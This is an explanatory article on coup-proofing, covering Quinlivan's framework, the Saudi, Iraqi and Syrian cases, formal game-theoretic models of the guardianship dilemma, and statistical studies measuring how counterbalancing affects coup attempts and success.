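# Coup-proofing: how rulers guard against their own armies, and how well it works

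## What coup-proofing is and how rulers do it

Coup-proofing is the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. The definition comes from *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), a study of how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria made themselves hard to overthrow from within. A ruler needs armed men against foreign enemies and rebels, but those men can remove the ruler if enough of them agree. Some rulers respond by keeping the army small or poor. Others keep a large army and use rival forces, informers, favours and petty obstructions to make a coup difficult, unrewarding or dangerous for its officers.

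Quinlivan set out to explain how rulers in Syria and Iraq came to last so long in a region where coups had been routine. Arab states had 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Writers in the 1960s ranked Syria and Iraq among the most coup-prone countries in the world. Yet by 1999 Hafez al-Asad had ruled Syria for nearly 29 years and Saddam Hussein had ruled Iraq for 20, and both had survived military defeats that many observers had expected to end their rule.

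### What counts as a coup, and why a few units can carry one out

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting ruler. Powell and Thyne (2011) chose a definition like this in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* after comparing 14 earlier sources. Each part of the definition excludes some events. Police officers in Nepal who rebelled over bad rations were mutineers, because they made no move against the prime minister. The Tanzanian army that drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979 was a foreign invader and not part of the Ugandan state. A Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008 broke no law. Civilians inside the government can also attempt coups, as Senegal's prime minister did in 1962, though he failed for lack of military support.

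Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them as an excuse for repression. This rule is sensible, but it makes coup-proofing harder to measure. If the secret police break up a conspiracy before anybody acts, the data show no attempt, so a closely watched army can look the same in the data as a contented one.

Under the usual rule, a coup attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 lasted three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that the one-week line is somewhat arbitrary. Their dataset lists 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

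Plotters seldom command anything like a majority of the army. In Ghana in February 1966, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew Kwame Nkrumah. In the 1960s, the strategist Edward Luttwak described how a small group seizes a critical part of the state and uses it to cut the government off from the rest. *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines why the rest of the army lets this happen, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises the book. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has reason to do what the others are doing and so acts on a guess about them.

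When a colonel stationed a day's drive from the capital hears that tanks are outside the palace, the safest choice depends on what the other commanders will do. The colonel will probably lose a career or a life by resisting if the others accept the new rulers, or by joining the plot if the others resist. The colonel's own opinion of the president matters less than what the colonel expects the others to do. The plotters therefore need most of the army to believe that they have already won, so they head for the broadcasting station. Their announcement that they are in control is usually premature, as Singh explained to WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, but it becomes true if unit commanders believe it and fall into line. In the Turkish attempt of 2016, the plotters failed to shut down one television channel in time, and President Erdoğan appeared on it.

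Troops near the capital therefore have influence out of proportion to their numbers. They can reach the palace, the ministries and the transmitters while everyone else is still unsure what is happening, so coup-proofing concentrates on them.

### Quinlivan's five elements

To stage a coup, an officer must be able to carry it out, want to, and prepare for it without being discovered. Each method of coup-proofing works on one or more of these conditions. Sudduth's (2016) research review, *Coup-proofing and civil war*, uses the term only for measures that reduce an army's ability to stage a coup, and treats payments and privileges, which reduce its willingness, as a separate category. Quinlivan's definition covers both kinds of measure, and the three governments in Quinlivan's study used both at once.

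Rulers use special loyalties by putting relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the same sect into the posts from which a coup could start, while leaving the rest of the state open to a wider range of people. Filling officer posts or whole units with the ruler's own group is known as ethnic stacking. Relying on these loyalties mainly makes officers less willing to attempt a coup, since an officer whose family owes its position to the ruler stands to lose that position if the ruler falls. It also makes outsiders less able to attempt one, because they do not hold the posts they would need. Kinship does not guarantee loyalty, however. In 1984 the Syrian president's own brother, with four brigades in the Damascus area, faced the president's other forces for a month before backing down.

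A parallel military is a heavily armed force outside the regular army whose task is to protect the regime. According to Quinlivan, it has to be large enough, loyal enough and close enough to engage disloyal troops around the palace and other critical points. It need not be as large as the army or able to beat it in a civil war. It needs proper weapons, so that army officers have to take it into account, and it should report to the ruler through a channel outside the defence ministry. Its members must also believe that they can stand up to regular units. Rulers usually keep a bodyguard or presidential guard closer to themselves as well. Ehigiator (2026) reported in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* that Niger's presidential guard drove mutinous soldiers back from the palace in August 2026.

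Counterbalancing means dividing armed power among forces with separate chains of command. It makes a coup harder to carry out because the plotters have to defeat or win over a second force. It also undermines the expectation of success that a coup depends on. Officers elsewhere can no longer assume that everyone will give in, because one force exists specifically to fight a coup.

Security services with overlapping duties make plotters more likely to be caught. Quinlivan points out that a regime is exposed if its secret police stop working, whereas soldiers who stay passive in their barracks do it no harm. When several agencies do the same job and each reports directly to the ruler, they compete to serve him, and an agency that hides a plot risks being reported by another. A ruler who relies on one service lacks this check, and in Iraq in 1973 the sole security chief very nearly carried out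 a successful coup. A regime can also monitor the army from within. *Don’t turn around, der Kommissar’s in town* (2022) deals with political officers, loyalists whom a regime places in military units to watch for disloyalty.

The fourth element, surprisingly, is good training for regular officers, at least in the technical side of their profession. Quinlivan holds that this can make a regime safer. Competent officers know how much force an operation takes. If a parallel military might fight them, they will want a comfortable margin over it, so they will bring in more units. Each additional unit means more people to recruit and more messages that someone could intercept. Suppose, for illustration, that each officer the plotters approach has a one-in-twenty chance of reporting them. A plot that needs five officers then has about a 77 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs twenty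 has about a 36 per cent chance. Training therefore makes officers less willing to attempt a coup, because they understand the risks, and makes those who go ahead anyway more likely to be detected.

This is probably the weakest of the five. Quinlivan's evidence is that all three countries ran full systems of military education, from cadet academy to staff college. That shows individual officers could learn their trade, but not how well their units could operate together. Other rulers have taken the opposite course. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) describes armies that demote or punish capable officers and restrict training exercises. Quinlivan would presumably answer that a regime should cultivate skill while breaking up the army's corporate identity, its officers' sense of belonging to one body with interests of its own, but a ruler who fears a coup may doubt that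 the two can be separated.

Rulers use money to fund their other coup-proofing methods and to buy goodwill. Oil revenue let Saudi Arabia and Iraq arm their parallel forces and still give something to groups outside the inner circle. Syria had less cash, so it rewarded supporters with import licences and let them share in smuggling. Payments can backfire, because a well-funded army is better equipped to seize power if it becomes unhappy. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* argues that extra resources should make soldiers less inclined to attempt a coup but more likely to succeed if they do. Payments also have to continue, and LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* notes that an economic downturn makes them unaffordable.

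### Purges, rotation and smaller obstructions

Rulers also use tools that Quinlivan does not list separately. One is the purge, the removal of officers whose loyalty the ruler doubts. According to Sudduth, the aim is to remove enough rivals and put loyal followers in the key positions, so that the remaining critics are too weak to stage a coup. A purge directly reduces officers' ability to act against the ruler, but it could make them more or less willing to try, since it frightens some and may persuade others that they have little to lose by moving first.

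Rotation means transferring commanders so often that none builds a personal following. A colonel who arrived four months ago does not know which captains would obey an illegal order, and asking them is dangerous. Rotation therefore reduces commanders' ability to stage a coup and somewhat raises the chance of detection. It also weakens the army in war, because troops fight better under officers they know.

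Rulers also limit communication and joint training. If infantry and armoured units never exercise together and their commanders rarely talk, they will find it hard to coordinate an attack on either an enemy or the palace. Quinlivan reports that the Saudi air force commonly restricted fuel on training flights, which limits how far a pilot can fly. Restricting ammunition would work similarly, because a tank battalion is not much of a threat while its shells are in a depot that someone else guards. These measures reduce officers' ability to stage a coup but do not make them more loyal to the regime.

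### The arithmetic of a community of trust

Most of these methods require people the ruler can trust, and their number is limited. Quinlivan calls such a group a community of trust. Its members are bound by family, tribe or religion and are willing to act together. He works out how large a force such a community can supply.

If all of a group's men of military age serve, they form a force of 1,000 × *g* × *m* for every 1,000 inhabitants, where *g* is the group's share of the population and *m* is the share of the population made up of men of military age. Syria's Alawites, the religious minority to which the Asad family belonged, were about 12 per cent of the population, and men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 per cent of Syrians. If the Alawites had the same age structure as the whole population, they could supply 1,000 × 0.12 × 0.114, or about 13.7 men per 1,000 inhabitants. Including men in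 their forties raises the figure to 18.4.

The United States had slightly more than two uniformed police officers per 1,000 people. Northern Ireland, where security forces had to contain an armed conflict, had as many as 20 security personnel per 1,000. If every Alawite man in the age group served, the Alawites alone could police Syria several times more heavily than an orderly country needs and could approach Northern Ireland's level. If only one in four served, the force would shrink to 3.4 per 1,000, which is enough for ordinary times but far too few for a general uprising.

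The size of a field army depends on the enemy, not on the number of people to be kept in order. Quinlivan considers a division with 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers aged 20 to 39. In Iraq, men of that age made up 13.9 per cent of the population, so a community with the same age structure would need about 72,000 people to supply these soldiers, even if every eligible man joined. If only one in four joined, it would need nearly 290,000. Iraq's regular army had 18 divisions in the late 1990s, and Saddam Hussein's own tribe was about 0.1 per cent of the population.

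Guarding the capital and fighting at the front also require the same trusted men. If a trusted minority fills the front line, nobody is left to watch the capital, and casualties come out of the group on which the regime rests. Rulers with serious foreign enemies therefore have to arm people they do not trust. By placing a small reliable force between the palace and the army, a ruler can risk keeping an army much larger than the trusted minority could fill.

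### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi royal family shows that even a very small group can use such an arrangement. The al-Saud were about 0.2 per cent of the country's population when Quinlivan wrote. By the same formula, they could supply about three men of military age for every 10,000 inhabitants. That was enough to fill ministries and military commands but little else, so they recruited soldiers from the tribes.

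Ibn Saud, the founder of the kingdom, conquered much of Arabia in the early twentieth century with Bedouin tribesmen, levies from the towns and the Ikhwan, a religious brotherhood of warriors. In 1929 the Ikhwan revolted because they wanted to keep raiding across the new borders, while Ibn Saud wanted a settled state. Many of the tribes stayed with Ibn Saud and helped defeat the Ikhwan. The loyal tribes' fighters, known as the White Army, later became the Saudi National Guard, and seventy years afterwards the Guard was still recruiting from the same tribes. The regular army drew heavily on the Hejaz, the western region that Ibn Saud had taken from a rival king. The two forces came from different populations, with different histories of loyalty to the royal family.

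The government also separated the two forces geographically. After a defence survey in 1974, it moved the regular army to purpose-built military cities on the edges of the country, near trouble spots and invasion routes. Under a separate plan, it stationed part of the Guard at Hufuf to protect the oil installations of the Eastern Province, where much of the population is Shiite. Most of the Guard's other large units went to Riyadh, Jeddah and Ha'il, which placed them between the capital and the army. At the end of the 1990s the army had nine brigades and a regiment of royal guards, while the National Guard had eight brigades, three of them mechanised. The Guard's lighter infantry served under tribal leaders and also did internal security work.

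The Guard's payroll also subsidized the tribes. It let families stay on their traditional lands as formed military units, and each payment renewed their personal tie to the royal house. The Guard thus combined trusted recruits, a parallel force and money in one institution. Saudi Arabia also avoided a common drawback of coup-proofing by making sure that regular units at the front had the best weapons in the arsenal, whereas Syria and Iraq gave new equipment to their regime-protection forces first.

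The separate chain of command protected the ruling family from its army, but it also protected the princes from one another, which Quinlivan's framework only partly captures. Tynan (2019), in *Diversionary Discourse*, describes how the king, the crown prince and other leading princes built separate fiefdoms from the 1970s onwards, among them the National Guard and the Ministry of Defence. Prince Abdullah, who led the Guard for decades before becoming king in 2005, was often at odds with the powerful branch of the family that held the defence and interior ministries. Each faction had its own armed men and none could easily dictate to the others, which helped to keep decisions a matter of consultation.

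That second protection broke down between 2015 and 2017. Muhammad bin Salman, a son of King Salman, became defence minister and in March 2015 took the country to war in Yemen. Two years later he replaced a cousin as heir to the throne. Tynan says he made both moves without the approval of other senior royals and calls the change of heir the first palace coup since 1964. It would not count as a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition, because the king remained on the throne. In November 2017 the king dismissed Abdullah's son Mutaib as head of the National Guard, which had been the last major power base outside the crown prince's control.

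One branch of the family has since remained in control. In August 2026, Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026) reported a new four-year cabinet term with the crown prince as prime minister and every minister still in place. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Al-Ruwaili Takes Command of Saudi Joint Forces* (2026) reported that in November the king also gave the chief of the general staff command of the joint forces, on the recommendation of Prince Khalid bin Salman, the defence minister and the crown prince's brother.

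Whether the new arrangement is safer depends on the source of the danger. An ambitious brigadier would still have to get past the Guard. A family quarrel is less likely to become a battle between two armies, because the rival princes no longer each command one. But nobody else in the family now has the forces to restrain the crown prince, and fewer people can stop a mistake at the top.

### Four questions for the evidence

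Quinlivan's main evidence that the methods work is that the Saudi, Iraqi and Syrian regimes were still in power in 1999. This is suggestive, but all three cases are regimes that survived, and regimes can survive for many reasons. A better test has to consider four questions separately.

A coup-proofing measure may make coup attempts more likely to fail without making them less frequent, or the reverse. Political scientist Erica De Bruin finds that counterbalancing makes attempts less likely to succeed but is not associated with fewer of them, according to Hamilton College's summary of her work, *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d'état*. One possible reason, which Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) sets out from De Bruin's book, is that rival forces breed resentment in the army and so provoke some of the attempts they later help to defeat.

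Coup-proofing may not keep a ruler in power longer, because officers are only one of the threats he faces. It apparently kept the army from overthrowing Saddam Hussein and the Asad family for decades, but a foreign invasion ended Saddam's rule in 2003 and a rebel offensive ended the Asads' in 2024.

Quinlivan found that coup-proofing left all three states with less usable military power than a count of their tanks and brigades would suggest. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) presents evidence that efforts to prevent coups raise the risk of civil war.

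## Formal models of the ruler and the guard

The trade-off between coups and civil war stems from the guardianship dilemma, which is that a force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. In the 1990s, the political scientist Peter Feaver described the problem as how to have armed forces that can do anything the government asks but do only what it asks.

Economists and political scientists have since built formal models of the dilemma, which work out mathematically what a few actors with stated aims would do if they moved in a fixed order. Konstantin Sonin, an economist who co-wrote one such model, compares it in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) to the toy atom of a high school physics class, which gives a rough idea of how things work but is a poor basis for exact forecasts. The models are useful mainly for finding the source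 of a disagreement, because several start from the same dilemma and reach opposite conclusions, often because of a single assumption.

### The basic dilemma

In the simplest version, the ruler first decides how strong a guard to build. The guard then decides whether to stay loyal or stage a coup. Finally, a threat from outside the government, such as a revolt or an invasion, may arrive. The ruler wants to survive both a coup and the outside threat. The guard wants pay and position, and would have more of both if it ruled. A stronger guard is more likely to win whether it fights for the ruler or against him.

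Some invented numbers illustrate the choice. Suppose that a revolt comes in a given year with probability *r*. A weak guard loses to it half the time and stages a successful coup with probability 0.02. A strong guard loses only a tenth of the time, but its chance of a successful coup is 0.12. If at most one of these dangers can strike in a year, the ruler's chance of falling is:

- with a weak guard, 0.5*r* + 0.02
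- with a strong guard, 0.1*r* + 0.12

The strong guard is safer when 0.4*r* exceeds 0.10, that is, when *r* exceeds 0.25. Treating the dangers as independent lowers this threshold only slightly, to about 0.249. A ruler who expects a revolt one year in ten therefore keeps the guard weak, while one who expects a revolt every other year arms the guard and accepts the higher chance of a coup.

This version makes the testable prediction that coups are more common where the outside threat is greater, because grave threats push rulers to build strong guards. The result depends on the figure of 0.12 staying fixed regardless of what the ruler pays or what happens outside the palace. Most later work challenges one of those two parts of the assumption.

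### Why the guard may not believe a promise

The obvious remedy is to pay the guard so well that it would gain nothing from a coup, which economists call paying an efficiency wage. But most of the reward lies in the future, when the ruler may no longer need the guard. While rebels are marching on the capital, the ruler can easily promise lifelong high pay. Once the guard has defeated the rebels, the ruler would do better to dismiss half of it, and the guard can foresee this.

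*Persistence of Civil Wars* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2009) models a government that faces a rebellion and chooses among three sizes of army. With a small army, the rebellion probably continues. A medium army ends the rebellion, and the government may later get a chance to shrink that army. An over-sized army also ends the rebellion but is too strong to shrink. Once the rebellion is over, a medium or over-sized army can stage a coup, which in this model always succeeds and brings permanent military rule.

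Let *M* be what a soldier would receive each year under military rule, and *C* the after-tax income of a civilian. Let *λ* be the chance in any year that the government can cut the army, and *β* the weight soldiers give to next year's income relative to this year's. Their condition for loyalty then simplifies to a minimum wage of

*w* = *M* + *βλ*(*M* − *C*) / (1 − *β*).

The first term matches what the soldier could get by seizing power. The second compensates him now for the risk of returning to civilian life for good. If *β* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.5 and military rule would pay soldiers twice a civilian's income, the government must pay them six and a half times a civilian's income to keep them loyal. If soldiers knew that nobody could ever cut the army, twice a civilian's income would be enough. When *λ* is high, the required wage can exceed what the government could raise in taxes, in which case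 a medium army leads to a coup.

Governments may therefore choose one of two policies that look bad. They may build an army larger than the war requires, because soldiers whom nobody can dismiss will accept less, or they may keep the army small and let the war continue. Acemoglu and colleagues offer Egypt under Hosni Mubarak as an example of the first policy and Zaire under Mobutu as an example of the second, but they do not test either case. A testable implication of the model is that governments will tolerate rebellions that do not affect the elite's income, such as those in remote districts without mines, and build strong armies against rebellions that threaten it.

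Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, ask the same question about rulers who know that a strong army may later remove them. In their model, a ruler who can commit to a high enough wage pays it, and one who cannot keeps the army small. Political conflict over public spending undermines the commitment. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, object that coups never happen in this model, since every ruler either pays the army enough or keeps it too weak to stage one. The model can therefore explain small armies but has trouble explaining the coups that have occurred.

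They also doubt that the government's promise is as worthless as Acemoglu and colleagues suppose. No government can disband an army overnight, so soldiers who see cuts coming can still threaten a coup, and that threat should keep their wages up. In the civil war model, however, a government that gets the chance to cut the army does so before the soldiers can react. The model's result depends heavily on this assumption, which probably fits a government that can retire a few hundred officers by decree better than one that has to close garrisons over several years.

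The promise is easier to believe when the country has a foreign enemy. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (2010), by the same three economists, models an army that a rich elite built to repress the poor and that a new democracy then inherits. If the army's only use was repression, the democracy has good reason to shrink it, and soldiers have reason to stage a coup before it does. If there is a foreign enemy, the democracy will continue to need soldiers. The model therefore predicts fewer coups in new democracies with serious foreign enemies than in equally poor and unequal ones without them. It also predicts that natural resources endanger new democracies, since whoever takes power captures the revenue.

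A shared past may also make a ruler's promises believable. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that rebel leaders who win power can make believable bargains with their commanders because they have already depended on one another through years of fighting. But a ruler can make his promises less believable by purging. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, compares a ruler whose inner circle is sure of keeping its place with one whose inner circle is as unsure of its future under him as under a challenger. In a numerical example with 300 insiders among 10,000 people, the first ruler has about 20,800 units of revenue left to spend as he likes, and the second has none because he must match the challenger's best offer. If this is right, rulers who purge often should have to pay the survivors more.

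In a model by the political scientist Milan Svolik, the promise at risk of being broken concerns policy instead of pay. The government agrees to adopt the army's preferred policy under certain conditions, but the army cannot observe whether those conditions hold, so the government is tempted to pretend that they never do. Soldiers must intervene now and then on suspicion, because otherwise the government would cheat every time. A coup can therefore occur even when the government has kept its word. Coups should be less common where officers sit in the cabinet and see how ministers reach decisions. McMahon and Slantchev reply that the matters soldiers care about most, such as the military budget, are hard to hide from them.

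### A guard that inherits the threat

McMahon and Slantchev dispute the other half of the assumption in their own model. In it, officers who seize power during a war or a rebellion benefit only if they first overcome the ruler's defences and then defeat the enemy the ruler was fighting.

The model has a ruler and a general. The general's present position is worth *b*, on a scale from 0 (dead or in prison) to 1 (ruling in person), and staging a coup costs *c*. Let *P* be the chance that the general's forces beat the ruler's defences and *Q* the chance that they beat the outside threat. A loyal general keeps *b* only if the threat fails, and so expects *bQ*. A disloyal one expects *PQ* − *c*. A coup therefore pays only if

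*Q*(*P* − *b*) > *c*.

A graver threat lowers *Q*, which shrinks the prize but leaves *c* unchanged. McMahon and Slantchev's graphs use 0.25 for *b* and 0.30 for *c*. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength, so a general four times as strong as the ruler's defences has a *P* of 0.8. If the outside threat is as strong as those defences, *Q* is also 0.8, the left side is 0.44, and the general stages a coup. If the threat is four times larger, *Q* drops to 0.5, the left side falls to 0.275, and the same general stays loyal.

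A ruler who knows how large the threat is can arm the general accordingly. When the threat is grave, the ruler can provide all the weapons the war requires. When it is moderate, the ruler withholds just enough weapons to make a coup unattractive. The country may then be badly defended, but in this model no coup occurs.

Coups become possible again when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does, which is likely, since assessing enemies is part of an army's job. The ruler then has to guess how serious the threat is. If he guesses that it is small, he supplies a small force, which stays loyal but may lose the war. If he guesses that it is large, he supplies a bigger one, and the general has both the means and the motive for a coup if the enemy turns out to be weak. On this account, the danger of a coup comes from misjudging the threat, so a serious threat that everyone can see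 carries comparatively little risk of one.

Suppose the guard in the earlier illustration can tell when a revolt is coming and never stages a coup that year. Coups then happen only in years without a revolt, a share of 1 − *r*, and the ruler's chance of falling is 0.5*r* + 0.02(1 − *r*) with a weak guard and 0.1*r* + 0.12(1 − *r*) with a strong one. The threshold value of *r* for arming the guard drops from 0.25 to 0.20. A ruler with a strong guard is now slightly safer when a revolt is certain (a 0.10 chance of falling) than when it is impossible (0.12).

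At *r* = 0.25, a ruler who does not know what the year will bring does best with a strong guard and falls with probability 0.115. A ruler who knew, and could arm or disarm the guard in time, would fall with probability 0.04. Arming the guard in time would be difficult, because training and equipping it takes longer than a revolt usually allows.

McMahon and Slantchev expect coups to be rarest in war, more frequent in international crises and most frequent in peacetime, when estimates of the enemy can diverge. Two statistical studies they cite fit this prediction. Piplani and Talmadge found fewer coups in countries at war, and Arbatli and Arbatli found fewer during crises. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that other mechanisms would produce the same pattern. For example, officers at the front have less opportunity to plot and find it harder to guess who would join them.

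McMahon and Slantchev use Mali's coup of March 2012 to show that a threat outlasts an overthrown government, because the new rulers still faced the Tuareg rebellion. But the case is awkward because the soldiers staged the coup during that rebellion, which evidently had not made them loyal enough to prevent it.

The order of moves also matters. In the model, the general must decide whether to attempt a coup before fighting the enemy, and the game ends with that fight. A real general can win the war first and then seize power with a full arsenal and no enemy left to face. McMahon and Slantchev recognise the problem and suggest that some rulers may prefer to keep a rivalry going. Their two arguments imply different timing for coups. The risk should grow as peace lengthens if disagreement about the enemy causes coups, but peak soon after a victory if an idle, well-armed force causes them.

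### Soldiers who change sides

In both versions so far, the guard can only obey or replace the ruler. Jack Paine's 2022 reframing of the dilemma also lets soldiers defect to the opposition. A serious revolt then no longer guarantees loyalty, because it may deter soldiers from taking power themselves while giving them a winning side to join.

The ruler's choice of guard also depends on how soldiers expect the opposition to treat them. Professional officers may hope to keep their ranks under a new government, whereas a guard of the ruler's relatives can expect prison or worse. Suppose, in the same illustration, that the strong guard is professional and changes sides in one revolt out of three, bringing the ruler down each time. The weak guard consists of relatives and always fights. In a revolt, the ruler now falls with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.1), or 0.4, with the strong guard, where 0.1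 is the chance that he falls even though the guard fights for him. With the weak guard, the probability is 0.5. The ruler now prefers the strong guard only if the probability of a revolt is above 0.50, a higher threshold than before. If the strong guard deserted in more than four revolts out of nine, the ruler would do better with the weak guard however likely a revolt was.

| What the guard may do | Chance of falling at *r* = 0.4, weak guard | Chance of falling at *r* = 0.4, strong guard | Strong guard safer when *r* exceeds |
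|---|---|---|---|
| Stage a coup, whatever the outside threat | 0.220 | 0.160 | 0.25 |
| Stage a coup only when no revolt is coming | 0.212 | 0.112 | 0.20 |
| The same, but the strong guard may also join a revolt | 0.212 | 0.232 | 0.50 |

At *r* = 0.4, the last change reverses the ruler's choice. This reversal depends entirely on the invented desertion rate, so evidence should focus on which kinds of soldiers desert and when facing what sort of opposition. If guards with good prospects under the opposition proved as loyal in revolts as guards without them, that would be strong evidence against this way of looking at the dilemma.

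### Loyal subordinates or able ones

A ruler chooses who commands the guard as well as how strong it is. Many writers hold that rulers face a loyalty–competence trade-off, in which choosing subordinates for loyalty means accepting less able ones. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin set out to explain where this trade-off comes from. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes their model as the first of the trade-off in autocracies.

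In this model, the ruler hires a vizier to deal with an enemy, and the vizier can betray the ruler by standing aside. An able vizier is better at judging how dangerous the enemy is, and therefore when betrayal is worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all plots would succeed if the vizier stood aside, and that a vizier who stands aside gains 3 units if the plot succeeds and loses 4 if it fails. A vizier who cannot tell which plots will succeed expects to lose half a unit by betrayal and stays loyal. One who judges plots correctly four times out of five expects to gain 1.6 units by betrayal whenever a plot looks likely to succeed (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4). The ruler must either pay that vizier enough to outweigh the gain or hire someone less able. But a completely incompetent vizier also serves the ruler badly, by wasting resources on enemies who pose no danger.

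Egorov and Sonin later built a dynamic model that also includes repression. In the model, repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose, so he puts more weight on loyalty. Rulers who have repressed heavily should therefore appoint less able people and make worse decisions. Researchers could test this against appointments if they can measure ability independently of the decisions it is supposed to explain.

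Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, derives the trade-off differently. In each period the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the ruler's chance of survival. He also does another job, such as running economic policy. His loyalty depends on his outside option, meaning what he could expect if the ruler fell. The next ruler will also want a good finance minister, so an able minister has less reason to be loyal to the present ruler than a mediocre one who would lose his job. This suggests that rulers should be able to tolerate talent in people whom no successor would employ. Evidence that rulers distrust such people as much as able officials with better prospects would weigh against the model.

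McMahon and Slantchev think rulers don't have to make the trade-off. In their model, an army's strength is the general's competence multiplied by the resources the general commands, and only the product affects the outcome of a battle or a coup. Because weapons cost money and competence is free, a ruler who wants a force of a given strength should appoint the ablest general available and ration the weapons. Choosing that general from a privileged group also helps, because the ruler can safely give more weapons to someone with less to gain from a coup. The model therefore implies that ethnic stacking should go with better performance in war, as long as the favoured group contains able officers, which contradicts much of what others have written about coup-proofed armies.

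McMahon and Slantchev use "competence" to mean the ability to win fights, and a ruler can offset too much of it by withholding ammunition. Egorov and Sonin use the word to mean judgement, which a shortage of ammunition does not impair. McMahon and Slantchev object that competence in Egorov and Sonin's vizier model has nothing to do with beating the enemy, and that a ruler whose vizier might lose the war would gain less by hiring one with poor judgement. The criticism is fair, but their own model assumes that able and less able generals see the threat equally well, whereas real generals presumably differ in both judgement and fighting ability.

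The two views differ most clearly on what happens to good commanders once a war ends. The view that rulers tolerate talented commanders only when an enemy threatens implies that they will remove them in peacetime, while McMahon and Slantchev's view implies that they will keep them. The careers of Saddam Hussein's generals offer some support for McMahon and Slantchev, since 19 of the 27 who held senior posts in the last two years of the Iran–Iraq war kept their positions or were promoted afterwards.

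## Statistical studies of counterbalancing and coups

In the formal models, the ruler's best choice depends on how often plotters attempt a coup, how often they succeed and how the army reacts to a new rival. Researchers have tried to estimate these from the record of coups since 1950. Most of them work with country-years. For every country in every year, they note whether anyone attempted a coup and whether it succeeded, then compare the years with divided armed forces to those with unified ones. They allow for other differences, such as income, economic growth, type of government and past coups.

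Their results conflict, partly because they disagree about how to measure division in the first place.

### Measuring how divided the armed forces are

The older measure is the effective number of forces, which counts rival ground forces but gives large ones more weight than small ones. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are each force's share of all ground personnel, then

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²).

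An army of 100,000 and a guard of 25,000 have shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The squares of these shares, 0.64 and 0.04, add up to 0.68, and 1 / 0.68 is about 1.47. Two equal forces give 2, three give 3, and an army with no rival gives 1.

The formula uses only the size of each force, not its location or whom it obeys, so a guard of 100,000 and an army of 25,000 would also score 1.47. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) and a 2020 book, De Bruin instead counted forces outside military command. She told Duck of Minerva that she used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, press reports and other sources to record the supervision, staffing, equipment and deployment of security forces in 110 countries. Her dataset lists 375 forces between 1960 and 2010. Jin (2024) reuses these data in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement* and explains the main rule, which counts a force as a counterweight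 if it answers to the regime outside the regular chain of command and has troops within 60 miles of the capital.

Some invented armies show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Ground forces | Effective number | Counterweights outside military command |
|---|---|---|
| Army of 100,000; palace guard of 2,000 under the president | 1.04 | 1 |
| Army of 100,000; guard of 25,000 in the capital under the president | 1.47 | 1 |
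| Army of 100,000; five separate forces of 5,000 in the capital under the president | 1.54 | 5 |
| Army of 50,000 and marines of 50,000, both under the defence ministry | 2.00 | 0 |

A small guard next to the palace barely raises the effective number, although Quinlivan argued that a parallel military need not match the army to be useful. The highest effective number here belongs to a country whose two forces obey the same minister. De Bruin's count avoids both problems but treats a guard of 2,000 the same as one of 25,000. Researchers have also questioned the consistency of the figures used to calculate the effective number, which come from *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

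### Estimates that use the effective number

Jonathan Powell's 2012 article, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, covers the world from 1961 to 2000. Any study of coup success can observe outcomes only for coups that are attempted, and plotters with poor prospects tend not to attempt them. The article deals with this problem.

Suppose a country without a guard has ten strong plots, which succeed 80 per cent of the time, and ten weak ones, which succeed 20 per cent of the time. All twenty go ahead, and ten succeed. A guard then cuts the two success rates to 60 and 10 per cent, and the weak plotters give up. Of the ten remaining attempts, six succeed. The overall success rate has risen from 50 to 60 per cent, even though the guard made every plot less likely to work and prevented four successful coups.

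Powell therefore used a selection model, which has one equation for whether an attempt occurs and another for whether it succeeds. The second equation allows for unmeasured reasons why some plotters went ahead and others did not. He concluded that both counterbalancing and generous funding for the army deter coups. But Jin points out that the evidence on counterbalancing depends on the measure. The effective number had no statistically significant relationship with either attempts or success, meaning that chance could easily explain the pattern. Having paramilitary forces was associated with fewer attempts and a lower rate of success.

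Because the effective number had shown no effect, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) examined it again in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*. They argued that the risk of a coup falls as the armed forces become more divided, is lowest at about two equally strong forces, and may then rise again. A straight line fitted to such a curve can be nearly flat. Using data for 1975 to 1999, they found strong support for the curve in coup attempts but not in coup outcomes. In a later summary, Jin described the risk as rising up to the turning point, which reverses the first half of the finding.

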